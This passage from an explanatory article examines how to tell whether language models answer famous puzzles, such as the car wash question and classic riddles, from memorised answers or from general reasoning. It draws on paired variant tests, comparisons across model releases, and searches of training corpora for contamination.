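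Automatic scoring can introduce a similar error. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the replies and gave it the same description of the hidden requirement for both versions of each pair. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the reply, it made no mistakes in 480 cases.

### Riddles without the trick

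Old riddles are a better place to look for memorised answers, because they have been on the internet for decades. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 of them and edits each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation.

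Nine models answered each riddle ten times. They got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. One hundred adults, who each answered six riddles, did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals. In 90.8% of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models gave a trick answer to a question that no longer needed one.

The researchers also checked which riddles the models had memorised, by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking for the rest word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. If the chance of success started at 50%, it would rise to 59% on the original and fall to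 43% on the altered version.

These effects are modest, but recall went with better results on the original and worse results on the twin, as we would expect if the model were using a memorised answer. If recall were just a sign of a more capable model, it should go with better results on both versions.

| Model | Originals recalled nearly word for word | Originals solved | Altered versions solved |
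|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved most of the altered versions, while Claude failed most of them. So a model can have memorised a riddle and still solve an altered version of it.

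Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used a reasoning mode. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left them little room to work anything out in the reply.

### Results with reasoning on

Two earlier studies included reasoning models. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. With those numbers they can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

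| Model | Reasoning model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | Yes | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The reasoning models did much better than the other models on the trivial versions, but they still scored lower on them than on the originals. In 22 of its 97 replies, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to the original puzzle's. It solved the altered chameleon puzzle correctly, but it adapted the original's proof and never mentioned that two of the groups were now equal in size. A correct answer to an altered puzzle is therefore not perfect evidence of understanding either.

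*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found the same kind of improvement. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Google's models solved 58.4% with reasoning and 48.3% without, and Anthropic's solved 54.4% with reasoning and 46.3% without.

In their item-by-item comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Anthropic's reasoning model solved 37 that the model it was compared with missed, but missed 25 that the other solved. A model that does better overall can still fail on an altered puzzle that a weaker one solves, which the averages don't show.

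All these comparisons are between different models, so some of the improvement may come from other differences in training. The closest match is between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version, which Malek and colleagues tested on 64 of the altered puzzles. The Thinking version scored 36% and the standard version 53%. The models are also old. Li and colleagues used newer ones, but only at their default reasoning settings. A direct test would give the altered riddles to one current model with reasoning off and then on.

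### Other reasons for failing a pair

Some altered riddles have more than one defensible answer. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge and without getting any fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers mention a frozen river as another plausible explanation, but they count a reply as correct only if it matches the official answer. A model could lose the point for a reply no less plausible than the official one.

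Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found that several riddles had other sensible answers. In their main results, they count these as correct too, even the answer that the cowboy's horse is named Sunday in the riddle where he leaves on Monday. The models did much worse on the altered riddles under either scoring method.

A model might also treat the change as a typing error. In another variant from *Phantom Recall*, three ants at the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. They are all going the same way, so they can't collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude all gave the original puzzle's answer, a 75% chance of a collision. In one reply, the model explained that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a fair guess given the odd wording.

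The error on the lion riddle is harder to excuse. In the original, a prisoner can safely enter a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. The altered version says three days. The same three assistants repeated the new number, so they had evidently processed the change, but they justified the old answer with the false claim that lions would be dead, or too weak to be dangerous, after three days without food.

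A tester can reduce this problem by adding that the wording is deliberate, or by asking the model to restate the question first. Either addition changes the prompt, so the tester has to add it to the original too. Most of Li and colleagues' pairs have no famous original for a model to restore, so the typing-error explanation doesn't apply to them.

Even a model that has the relevant knowledge can fail to use it. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could lead a model to do a calculation instead of noticing the flaw. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this mistake 54.8% of the time. They chose requests that had made a model fail, so this isn't an estimate of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

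The models often pointed out the flaw and went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in about 56% of the cases where it recognised the trap, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 17%. Wu and colleagues report 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but that figure leaves out the cases where the model recognised the trap and properly refused.

When the researchers took some of these failures and asked about the underlying fact without the task, four models got more than 90% right. They did this only for cases where the model had already noticed the flaw, so we learn less about the others. A short instruction to check feasibility first also raised the scores of two models. But every request in the benchmark has a flaw, so a model that had only become more likely to object to any request would improve too. Testing matching requests without a flaw would show whether that had happened.

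People over-apply habits as well. Li and colleagues' human raters made the cautious choice in 10% of cases where it wasn't needed, so an occasional failure doesn't show that a person or model can't reason about the problem. The reversed human results in *The Riddle Riddle* are also less of a contrast than they seem, because the study excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. *The Riddle Riddle* therefore compared models that had often memorised the riddles with people who mostly hadn't. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer that the horse is named Sunday.

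Fascendini and colleagues discuss the related objection that expecting a trick is reasonable because nearly all riddles have one. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this particular riddle needs one. That seems right for the question here, since a model that answers out of habit is still giving a default answer, even if the habit is reasonable.

### Telling a stored answer from a default

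A model that says "drive" for both the car wash and the gift card has failed the pair, but the failure could come from a stored answer or from a default. To find out which, the tester needs a second pair that isn't famous.

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial versions of their puzzles in a new setting with the same logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. If the models were just treating every puzzle as difficult, both versions should have suffered about equally, so at least part of the trouble came from the familiar wording. For o3, though, the difference is only about three puzzles. Language models also drafted the rewritten versions, which people then checked, so the new wording may have been clearer than the old.

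For the car wash, the second pair could involve a tyre shop. These are the answers to expect when both shops are 50 metres away:

| Errand | Model that works out what is needed | Stored answer | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car at the car wash | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Buy a gift card at the car wash | Walk | Often "drive" | Drive |
| Get new tyres fitted at the tyre shop | Drive | Often "walk" | Drive |
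| Pay a bill at the tyre shop | Walk | Walk | Drive |

The last row is the most useful for telling the two failures apart, because a stored answer to the car wash prompt would not explain why a model recommends driving somewhere to pay a bill. A real test would need many shops and errands, since results vary so much between scenarios. Even then, training on the car wash prompt could have taught the model to recommend driving everywhere, and the test could not distinguish that model from one that had picked up the habit elsewhere.

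## Compare releases of the model

If a model recommends driving for every errand, its answers alone can't show whether it learned to do so from the car wash prompt. Comparing it with releases that finished training before the prompt existed can help. People also make the weaker argument that a model must have a general ability if it has answered "drive" through four releases, because a stored answer would not have lasted that long.

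### Why a right answer survives

Davis and Marcus (2022), two long-standing critics of language models, point out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that a later version isn't guaranteed to solve a problem an earlier one solved. Developers don't aim for that or measure it. So it is informative when a right answer persists across releases. It may come from a general ability, which developers want to keep and improve.

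A memorised answer can also persist from one release to the next. The effect of seeing an example once fades during later training, but a developer who reuses the same fine-tuning set for the next release trains the new model on it again.

Copies of the puzzle also accumulate on the web. Kévin's post had 1,499 points on Hacker News by the time Jo wrote about it, and people have been reposting and explaining the question ever since. Newer training data from the web will contain the puzzle more often, so a memorised answer may become more firmly fixed with each release.

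Finally, developers often train a new model on replies written by another model, which is called distillation. If those replies include a correct answer to the car wash question, the new model can learn it even if its developer has never heard of the puzzle. It might also learn the other model's general habit of checking what an errand requires. Either way, the two models' correct answers shouldn't count as separate successes, because one model learned from the other.

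### How little four releases prove

Some invented numbers show how weak the argument from survival is. Suppose a stored answer has a 90% chance of surviving each new release, and an answer that comes from a general ability has a 98% chance. If the releases are independent, the chance of surviving four of them is 0.90⁴, or 66%, for the stored answer and 0.98⁴, or 92%, for the general ability. The ratio is

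$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^4 \approx 0.71$$

After four successful releases, someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should put the probability of the general ability at only about 58%.

Now suppose the tester writes ten new variants, and the model solves them all. A model with the general ability solves each with probability 0.95, and a model with only a stored answer solves each with probability 0.30. The ratio in favour of the general ability is then

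$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.30}\right)^{10} \approx 100{,}000$$

With these numbers, one solved variant provides as much evidence as 13 or 14 successful releases. Continued success across releases is weak evidence because we would expect it whether the model memorised the answer or worked it out.

Both calculations wrongly treat releases as independent. Suppose that in 80% of cases the developer keeps reusing the example and the stored answer always survives, while in the other 20% the answer has a 50% chance of surviving each release. Its chance of surviving the first release is still 90%, but its chance of surviving all four is now 81%. This raises the ratio from 0.71 to 0.88, even closer to 1.

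The variants aren't independent either. If "drive" is the right answer to all ten, a model that says "drive" by default will get them all right. If there is a 5% chance that a model without the general ability has this default, the ratio drops from 100,000 to about 12. Paired tests would raise the ratio, but more variants of the same sort would hardly change it.

### Models trained before the prompt existed

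Dates are much stronger evidence. A model can't have memorised a prompt that nobody had written when its training ended.

The five models that chose "drive" in all ten of Wunderlich's runs in February 2026 were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Four came out in 2025. Anthropic released the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, at the beginning of February, so it must have finished nearly all of the model's training before Kévin's question spread. Memorising that question is therefore not a plausible explanation for any of the five models' answers.

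A model's release date is often more useful here than its official training cut-off, which usually describes the pretraining text and may not cover newer fine-tuning examples. But the release date only helps if the developer hasn't changed the model since and the model isn't searching the web.

Wunderlich's results also show how much the answer varied between releases before any developer could have reacted to the prompt:

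| Developer | Earlier release | "Drive" in 10 runs | Later release | "Drive" in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok-3 | 0 | Grok-4 | 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 | GPT-5.2 | 0 |

Two developers' models went from never being right to always being right without the famous prompt. If the same jump had happened in April, many people would have taken it as proof that the developer had patched the answer. A sudden improvement is therefore poor evidence of a stored answer.

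OpenAI's result went the other way, and GPT-5.1 also scored 0. A change in settings may explain this. Wunderlich used each provider's defaults, and OpenAI's API defaults made GPT-5 reason before answering, but not GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2.

An early date rules out memorisation of the prompt, but not luck or a default answer. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, answered correctly when Wunderlich first called it, but it had neither memorised the answer nor worked out that the car had to be there. Its reasoning was that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving. In the ten repeat runs, its reasoning was the same, but its answer was "walk" every time.

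The paired tests by Li and colleagues help to rule out a default of making the cautious choice in Claude Opus 4.6. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually made that choice even when the requirement was gone, but in the rest its answer generally changed when it should. These results and its release date make Opus 4.6 the best-supported case of a model that answers the car wash question correctly through a general ability.

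That conclusion applies only to Opus 4.6. A later Claude model may have trained on hundreds of copies of the puzzle. It is reasonable to guess that the later model solves the puzzle with a general ability, because its developer had already built a model that solved it without those copies, but the later model could also have a stored answer.

### Older versions of a new prompt

The relevant date is when a prompt first appeared, which may be long before it became famous. One prompt Davis and Marcus used to test GPT-3 in 2020 was a brief story in which Janet and Penny discuss buying Jack a top. Marcus mentions in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that they borrowed it, with attribution, from work Eugene Charniak published in 1972. A model with a 2019 training cut-off could easily have trained on the story.

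Kévin's question may also have precursors with the same logic, such as an old joke about somebody who sets off for a repair shop and leaves the broken thing at home. But a model that learned from such a joke and applied its logic to a car wash would be generalising, because the joke isn't a near-duplicate of the prompt. Only an earlier copy of nearly the same question would undermine the argument from dates.

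This argument doesn't work with the original prompt if the model was trained after February 2026. The tester can instead write new questions, which are newer than any existing model. Li and colleagues recorded a cryptographic hash of their scenarios before running any model on them. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text changes the code completely. A tester can publish the hash straight away and the questions later, and anyone can then check that the questions haven't changed.

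The same private questions can be useful for testing several releases, but each test sends them to the developer's servers. From there, they could end up in future training data. Horrocks deletes each chat after recording the answer, partly for this reason, according to the methodology page of *The Carwash Test*. Deleting the chats reduces the risk but can't eliminate it.

### Measuring the change on variants as well

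If a tester has one release from before the prompt became famous and one from after, they can compare how much each improved on the famous prompt and on its variants:

$$D = (F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}) - (V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}})$$

*F* is the success rate on the famous prompt, *V* is the average success rate on the variants, and *D* is the improvement in *F* minus the improvement in *V*. If *F* rose by 80 percentage points and *V* by 10, *D* is 70 points, which would suggest that the developer trained the model on the famous prompt or that the prompt was in the web text used for training. If both rose by 80 points, *D* is zero, and a broader improvement explains the change.

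When you test both releases instead of only the new one, the variants needn't be exactly as hard as the original. If they are 15 points harder for both releases, the difference cancels out. It won't cancel exactly near 0% or 100%, because a prompt that the old release solved 95% of the time can't improve by more than five points.

No published study has enough data to calculate *D* properly for the car wash prompt, but there is some relevant data for two OpenAI releases. With thinking on, GPT-5.4 failed Horrocks's question in May and GPT-5.5 passed. Wu and colleagues tested both models on their requests that can't work. GPT-5.5 avoided the trap in 45.5% of these and GPT-5.4 in 41.2%. Among requests where a tool lacked something essential, such as the slotted spoon for carrying water, the rate rose from 36.9% to 52.8%. So GPT-5.5 was also better at some unfamiliar problems with missing requirements,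 and its success on the car wash prompt needn't come from memorisation. This evidence is weak because Horrocks ran each setting only once and the tool requests aren't much like the car wash prompt.

Newer releases don't always do better on such problems. Claude improved from 44.5% in Opus 4.6 to 54.8% in Opus 4.7, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.4%, compared with 23.8% for the older DeepSeek R1. Yet V4 Pro had the best selectivity in Li and colleagues' tests. A model that handles a simple choice between two options may still be drawn into the calculations suggested by Wu and colleagues' requests.

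### The car wash answer after February

Horrocks has the longest published record of how answers to the car wash prompt changed. In each run, he opened a new chat in a consumer app, wrote that his car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away, asked whether to walk or drive, and scored the first reply. *The Carwash Test* reports his first round in March, when about half of 20 runs on nine systems failed. He added 18 runs by the end of April and 51 on 3 May, which he describes in *The Carwash Test, Part II*.

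Across all the runs before May, 13 of 38 failed (34%). In May, 21 of 51 failed (41%), but that round included three families he hadn't tested before, Qwen, Kimi and Lumo, which failed seven of their ten runs. Without them, the May failure rate was again 34%. The mix of other models and settings had also changed, so these rates don't show whether models got worse or stayed the same.

Following one system at a time is more informative. DeepSeek R1 was wrong on 27 April and right on 3 May. In April, its written reasoning reached the right answer, "drive", then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May, its reasoning also called the question a riddle but kept "drive". But Horrocks ran each setting only once on each date. A model that was right half the time on both dates would fail and then succeed 25% of the time, so DeepSeek's update between the two dates may have made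 no difference.

Mistral's results, by contrast, got worse. In March, Mistral 3 was right in two of its three modes. Mistral Medium 3.5 had replaced it by May and was right in none. One of the newer model's replies argued that driving would get the clean car dirty again, and another asked four questions without recommending anything. If the two versions were equally good, both right answers would still come from March 20% of the time by chance. One of those right answers came from a research mode that wrote a report with 56 sources, so it may also have found the puzzle online.

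The OpenAI results show that counting releases separately can be a mistake. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, that driving would be "more trouble than it's worth" and walking was "the clear winner". Horrocks got the same result from a new account. A tuned model often repeats itself, but four separately trained models are unlikely to choose the same 19 words. Horrocks concludes that the four releases shared one response path. ChatGPT may have used a single model for all four names when thinking was off, or returned a saved reply. A tester who counted four failures would probably be counting one failure four times, and the same could happen with right answers.

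With thinking on, the four versions did differ. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 were right, and GPT-5.4 was wrong. GPT-5.4 had also been wrong in March, so its failure was probably not just bad luck. The right answer apparently disappeared for one release and then came back.

Settings within one release can matter as much as differences between releases. Grok 4.3 gave a wrong answer after two seconds in its automatic mode, but a right one after four seconds in its fast mode and after 23 seconds in its expert mode. A tester who waits too long may be unable to repeat the earlier half of a comparison, because settings change and models are withdrawn. Anthropic replaced the thinking switch for Opus 4.6 with an adaptive mode and later brought the switch back, while Meta's Llama 4 assistant became unavailable.

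Horrocks planned another round for July with new distances and other variations, while users of Opper's polling tool kept asking the original question. In one poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In another, which Opper ran on 50 models, 36 answered "walk" and 13 answered "drive". The new polls included GLM-5, which had answered "drive" in eight of Wunderlich's ten runs but now answered "walk". A model that is right 80% of the time will sometimes be wrong, so this answer doesn't show that GLM-5 got worse.

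In a separate Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.8's answer was to drive, with the explanation that the car had to be at the car wash. Either a stored answer or a general ability would produce that response. In the polls, many models were still failing months after the question became famous, so public exposure alone wasn't enough to correct the answer in every model.

### Marcus's prompts, two years later

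People argued about later models and old failures well before the car wash prompt. In January 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. For instance, it continued a story about putting one cookie on each of four plates by giving the total as 24. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried some of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022. He reports in *My Bet* that it got five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one scores them, and 4.5 of six that an earlier GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a conceptually similar example for each prompt, to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. This was the right kind of check, although he didn't list the extra examples or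 their individual results.

Davis and Marcus objected to how he had chosen the prompts. Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvements but not deterioration. They therefore ran their full set of 80 examples on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that was probably also behind the March 2022 dispute:

| Year | Tests | Right | Wrong | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
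| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The 2020 tests used about the same 80 examples, mostly at two settings each. With samples of this size, an increase from 45% to 50% could easily be due to chance. One answer also went from right to wrong. The question was how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020, but the newer version answered five.

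Their objection matters because retesting only failures makes a model appear to improve even when nothing has changed. Suppose each prompt had a 45% chance of success in both years. A tester who reran six failures from 2020 would expect 2.7 successes, and would get at least four about 26% of the time. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so luck would have a smaller effect, but some of Alexander's improvement could easily be luck.

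The overall score has a weakness too, because Davis and Marcus scored so strictly that a better model could get almost the same result. They acknowledge that the newer model's mistakes were less bizarre and that it strayed off topic less. In one example, somebody has cold tomato soup but no spoon. The model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, but they marked the answer wrong because it also suggested asking for a fork.

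In his reply, Marcus accepted that newer models had solved some of his examples but argued that the general problems remained. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the examples might have been in it. This is possible, since his article with Davis came out in August 2020 and OpenAI said the newest pretraining text for the later model was from June 2021. But the article printed GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on it wouldn't necessarily have helped the model answer correctly.

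Marcus wrote that the important question was whether the general phenomenon would persist, whatever happened to his exact prompts. He offered to bet that he and Davis could still find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. That bet would not settle the question, because two experts who can try as many prompts as they like will find mistakes even in a model that is nearly always right.

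Li and colleagues' 100 pairs are a better test of it. In 2026, five of the ten models identified the hidden requirement about as often as the human raters did. So for everyday problems of this sort, Alexander was right to expect later models to overcome the general weakness, not just get the published examples right.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A year later, researchers seemed to have found an ability that a newer version had lost. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They told both to think step by step and asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

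Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore have scored 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without being able to tell the difference. They tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and reported the results in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The March version nearly always called these prime as well, while the June version nearly always called them composite. They concluded that GPT-4 had never been able to identify primes and that only its default answer had changed.

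Chen and colleagues then revised their study, adding 500 composite numbers so that half the numbers were prime and guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the June version of GPT-4 called numbers composite by default, since it did so for almost 99% of them. But the March version's 84.0% is far better than guessing, which doesn't fit their claim that it was just as bad.

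The disagreement probably arises because the two tests used different kinds of composite numbers. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5, which shows at a glance that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes in the revised test, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which is close to what it would score by calling numbers that end in an even digit or a 5 composite and all others prime.

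Its written reasoning fits this explanation. For 19,997, the March version listed all the primes it needed to try and wrote that none of them divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. It was right, since 19,997 is prime. But it also wrote that 4,323 wasn't divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

The June version had nevertheless stopped following the instruction to think step by step. It just answered, so its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. Roughly three-quarters of the drop from 84.0% to 51.1% therefore disappears if neither version writes out its reasoning.

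Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do under some prompt, from its behaviour, what it does under a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can change behaviour greatly while leaving most capabilities intact. Such a change could explain why a new release answers "drive" to the car wash question when the previous one answered "walk". The new release may have started reasoning before it answers, or its default answer may have changed. A paired test on both releases, with the same reasoning settings, could show which happened.

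Chen and colleagues also found that an update can turn many right answers wrong at once. They asked the models to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4 got 83.6% of these questions right in March but only 35.2% in June, when it had again stopped writing out the steps. At most 42% of its right answers in March can have stayed right in June, far below the 90% and 98% in the invented example.

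## Look for the example in the training data

If a model finished training after February 2026, its dates can't show whether it trained on the car wash prompt, so someone has to look for the prompt itself. A few developers publish all their training text, which anyone can search. With other models, a tester has to look for traces of the prompt in the model's replies or output probabilities.

### Searching an open corpus

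Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would be too slow, so search tools sort the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built an index that lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are then next to each other, and the tool can count them by finding the first and the last. Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds. A tester can also search for documents that contain several phrases, such as "wash my car" and "walk or drive", to find versions of the prompt with different words in between.

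Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed this kind of index and built it for 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. They then searched most of that text for questions from 24 popular tests. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

$$\eta = \frac{\text{strings that occur in the corpus}}{\text{strings in the question}}$$

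They called a question clean if η was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. They checked a sample from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, against a corpus of web pages dating up to 2022 and found that 27.7% of the sample was dirty.

The results varied a lot between corpora. For SQuAD, a reading test, 2.7% of the passages were dirty in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in the next. Failing to find a prompt in one crawl is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on other crawls never saw it.

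This method could also miss the car wash prompt even when the corpus contains it. Written as three sentences, the prompt has 78 characters and gives eight strings, all of which contain "50 meters". If the only copies in the corpus say "50 metres", η is zero and the method counts the prompt as clean.

A tester who finds a copy should read the whole document. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the test questions that had matches in a January 2025 crawl. About 64% appeared with the right answer, 30% appeared without it, and 3% were false matches. In an older corpus, one false match paired the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" with a line in an unrelated conversation. Many copies of the car wash prompt include a chatbot's wrong advice to walk.

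All the corpora in these two studies are older than Kévin's post, so they can't show whether a newer model trained on it. Searching them could still turn up an earlier version of the question.

### Copies that an exact search misses

Near-duplicates matter because models memorise from them too. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, added invented passages of 100 tokens to the training data of four small models, then measured how strongly the models memorised them. A copy with ten tokens changed contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A copy with half the tokens changed still contributed 13% to 19% as much.

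They also counted near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a training corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 near-duplicates in which about a tenth of the text differed. If each near-duplicate contributes 60% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, those 3,000 are equivalent to 1,800 more exact copies, so a search for exact matches would miss most of the model's exposure to the passage.

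Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning in these experiments. An article that explains the car wash puzzle in different words should therefore do little to help the model memorise the prompt's wording, but it could still teach the model the answer. A tester has to search by meaning to find such an article.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this for Olmo 3, using all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining text. A separate model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they kept the closest 0.1% of training texts and had Gemini 3 Flash judge up to 100 of them from each dataset.

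They checked the judge against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered identical or equivalent, but missed 17% to 30% of the pairs in which one problem covered only part of the other. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the unrelated pairs. With 100 unrelated candidates for each problem, that could still mean five or six false duplicates per problem, so they had a stronger model recheck the matches.

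No single filter that developers use to keep test questions out of training data removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates that this search found. A model may therefore have trained on many reworded versions of a prompt even if its developer reports filtering out the prompt itself.

### Tracing a reply

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from the model's reply instead of the prompt. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

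1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation.

OLMoTrace searches the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for the model OLMo 2 32B, including the fine-tuning data, in about 4.5 seconds. When the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found the same words on web pages. When the model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation in the fine-tuning data. That step, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, is standard arithmetic and could come from any number of problems.

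Many matches between a reply and the training data are only fragments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces a short biography of Celine Dion, and one of the matching stretches is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The tracing tool's developers warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the reply.

Small changes also break up the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after variables in code were renamed, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. In the car wash example, the word "drive" is too common to trace. Tracing the explanation around it might lead to an article about the puzzle, but a tester would still need to search for the prompt separately.

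### What a completion test proves

When the training data is secret, a tester can run a completion test, which means giving the model the start of a text and checking whether it reproduces the rest. Fascendini and colleagues used one to find out which riddles their models had memorised. A model that completes a long passage exactly has probably trained on it.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Then they gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages. They deleted all of these from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

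When they deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new model could still complete about 40% of them. A broader filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, reduced this to about 1% but also removed 31% of the training text.

They looked up a few of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of them in the data. One passage, an advertisement for an essay-writing service, appeared on other pages with different essay titles. Reproducing text learned from near-duplicates is also memorisation, so the model had probably memorised many of the 40%. The passages that survived the broader filter were mostly patterns, such as the letters of the alphabet or the ten times table, which a model can continue without having trained on that particular page.

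In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on these versions, then asked the models to complete the original texts.

| How they altered the text | Could the models complete the original? |
|---|---|
| Kept one short chunk and replaced the rest with random tokens | Mostly not with chunks of 25 tokens, and only some models with chunks of 100 |
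| Replaced tokens throughout the text with random ones | Yes, even the smallest model when half the tokens were random |
| Switched letters at random between capitals and lower case | Generally yes |

Larger models did better, and some settings needed only a few dozen updates. A search for long runs of matching tokens would catch many of the versions made from chunks, but it could miss the other two kinds. Switching capitals breaks up the runs because "car wash" and "cAr WaSh" are made of different tokens, although a person would immediately recognise them as the same words.

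A model may have memorised a prompt from altered versions even if a search finds no copy of it. It can also complete a text that was not in its training data.

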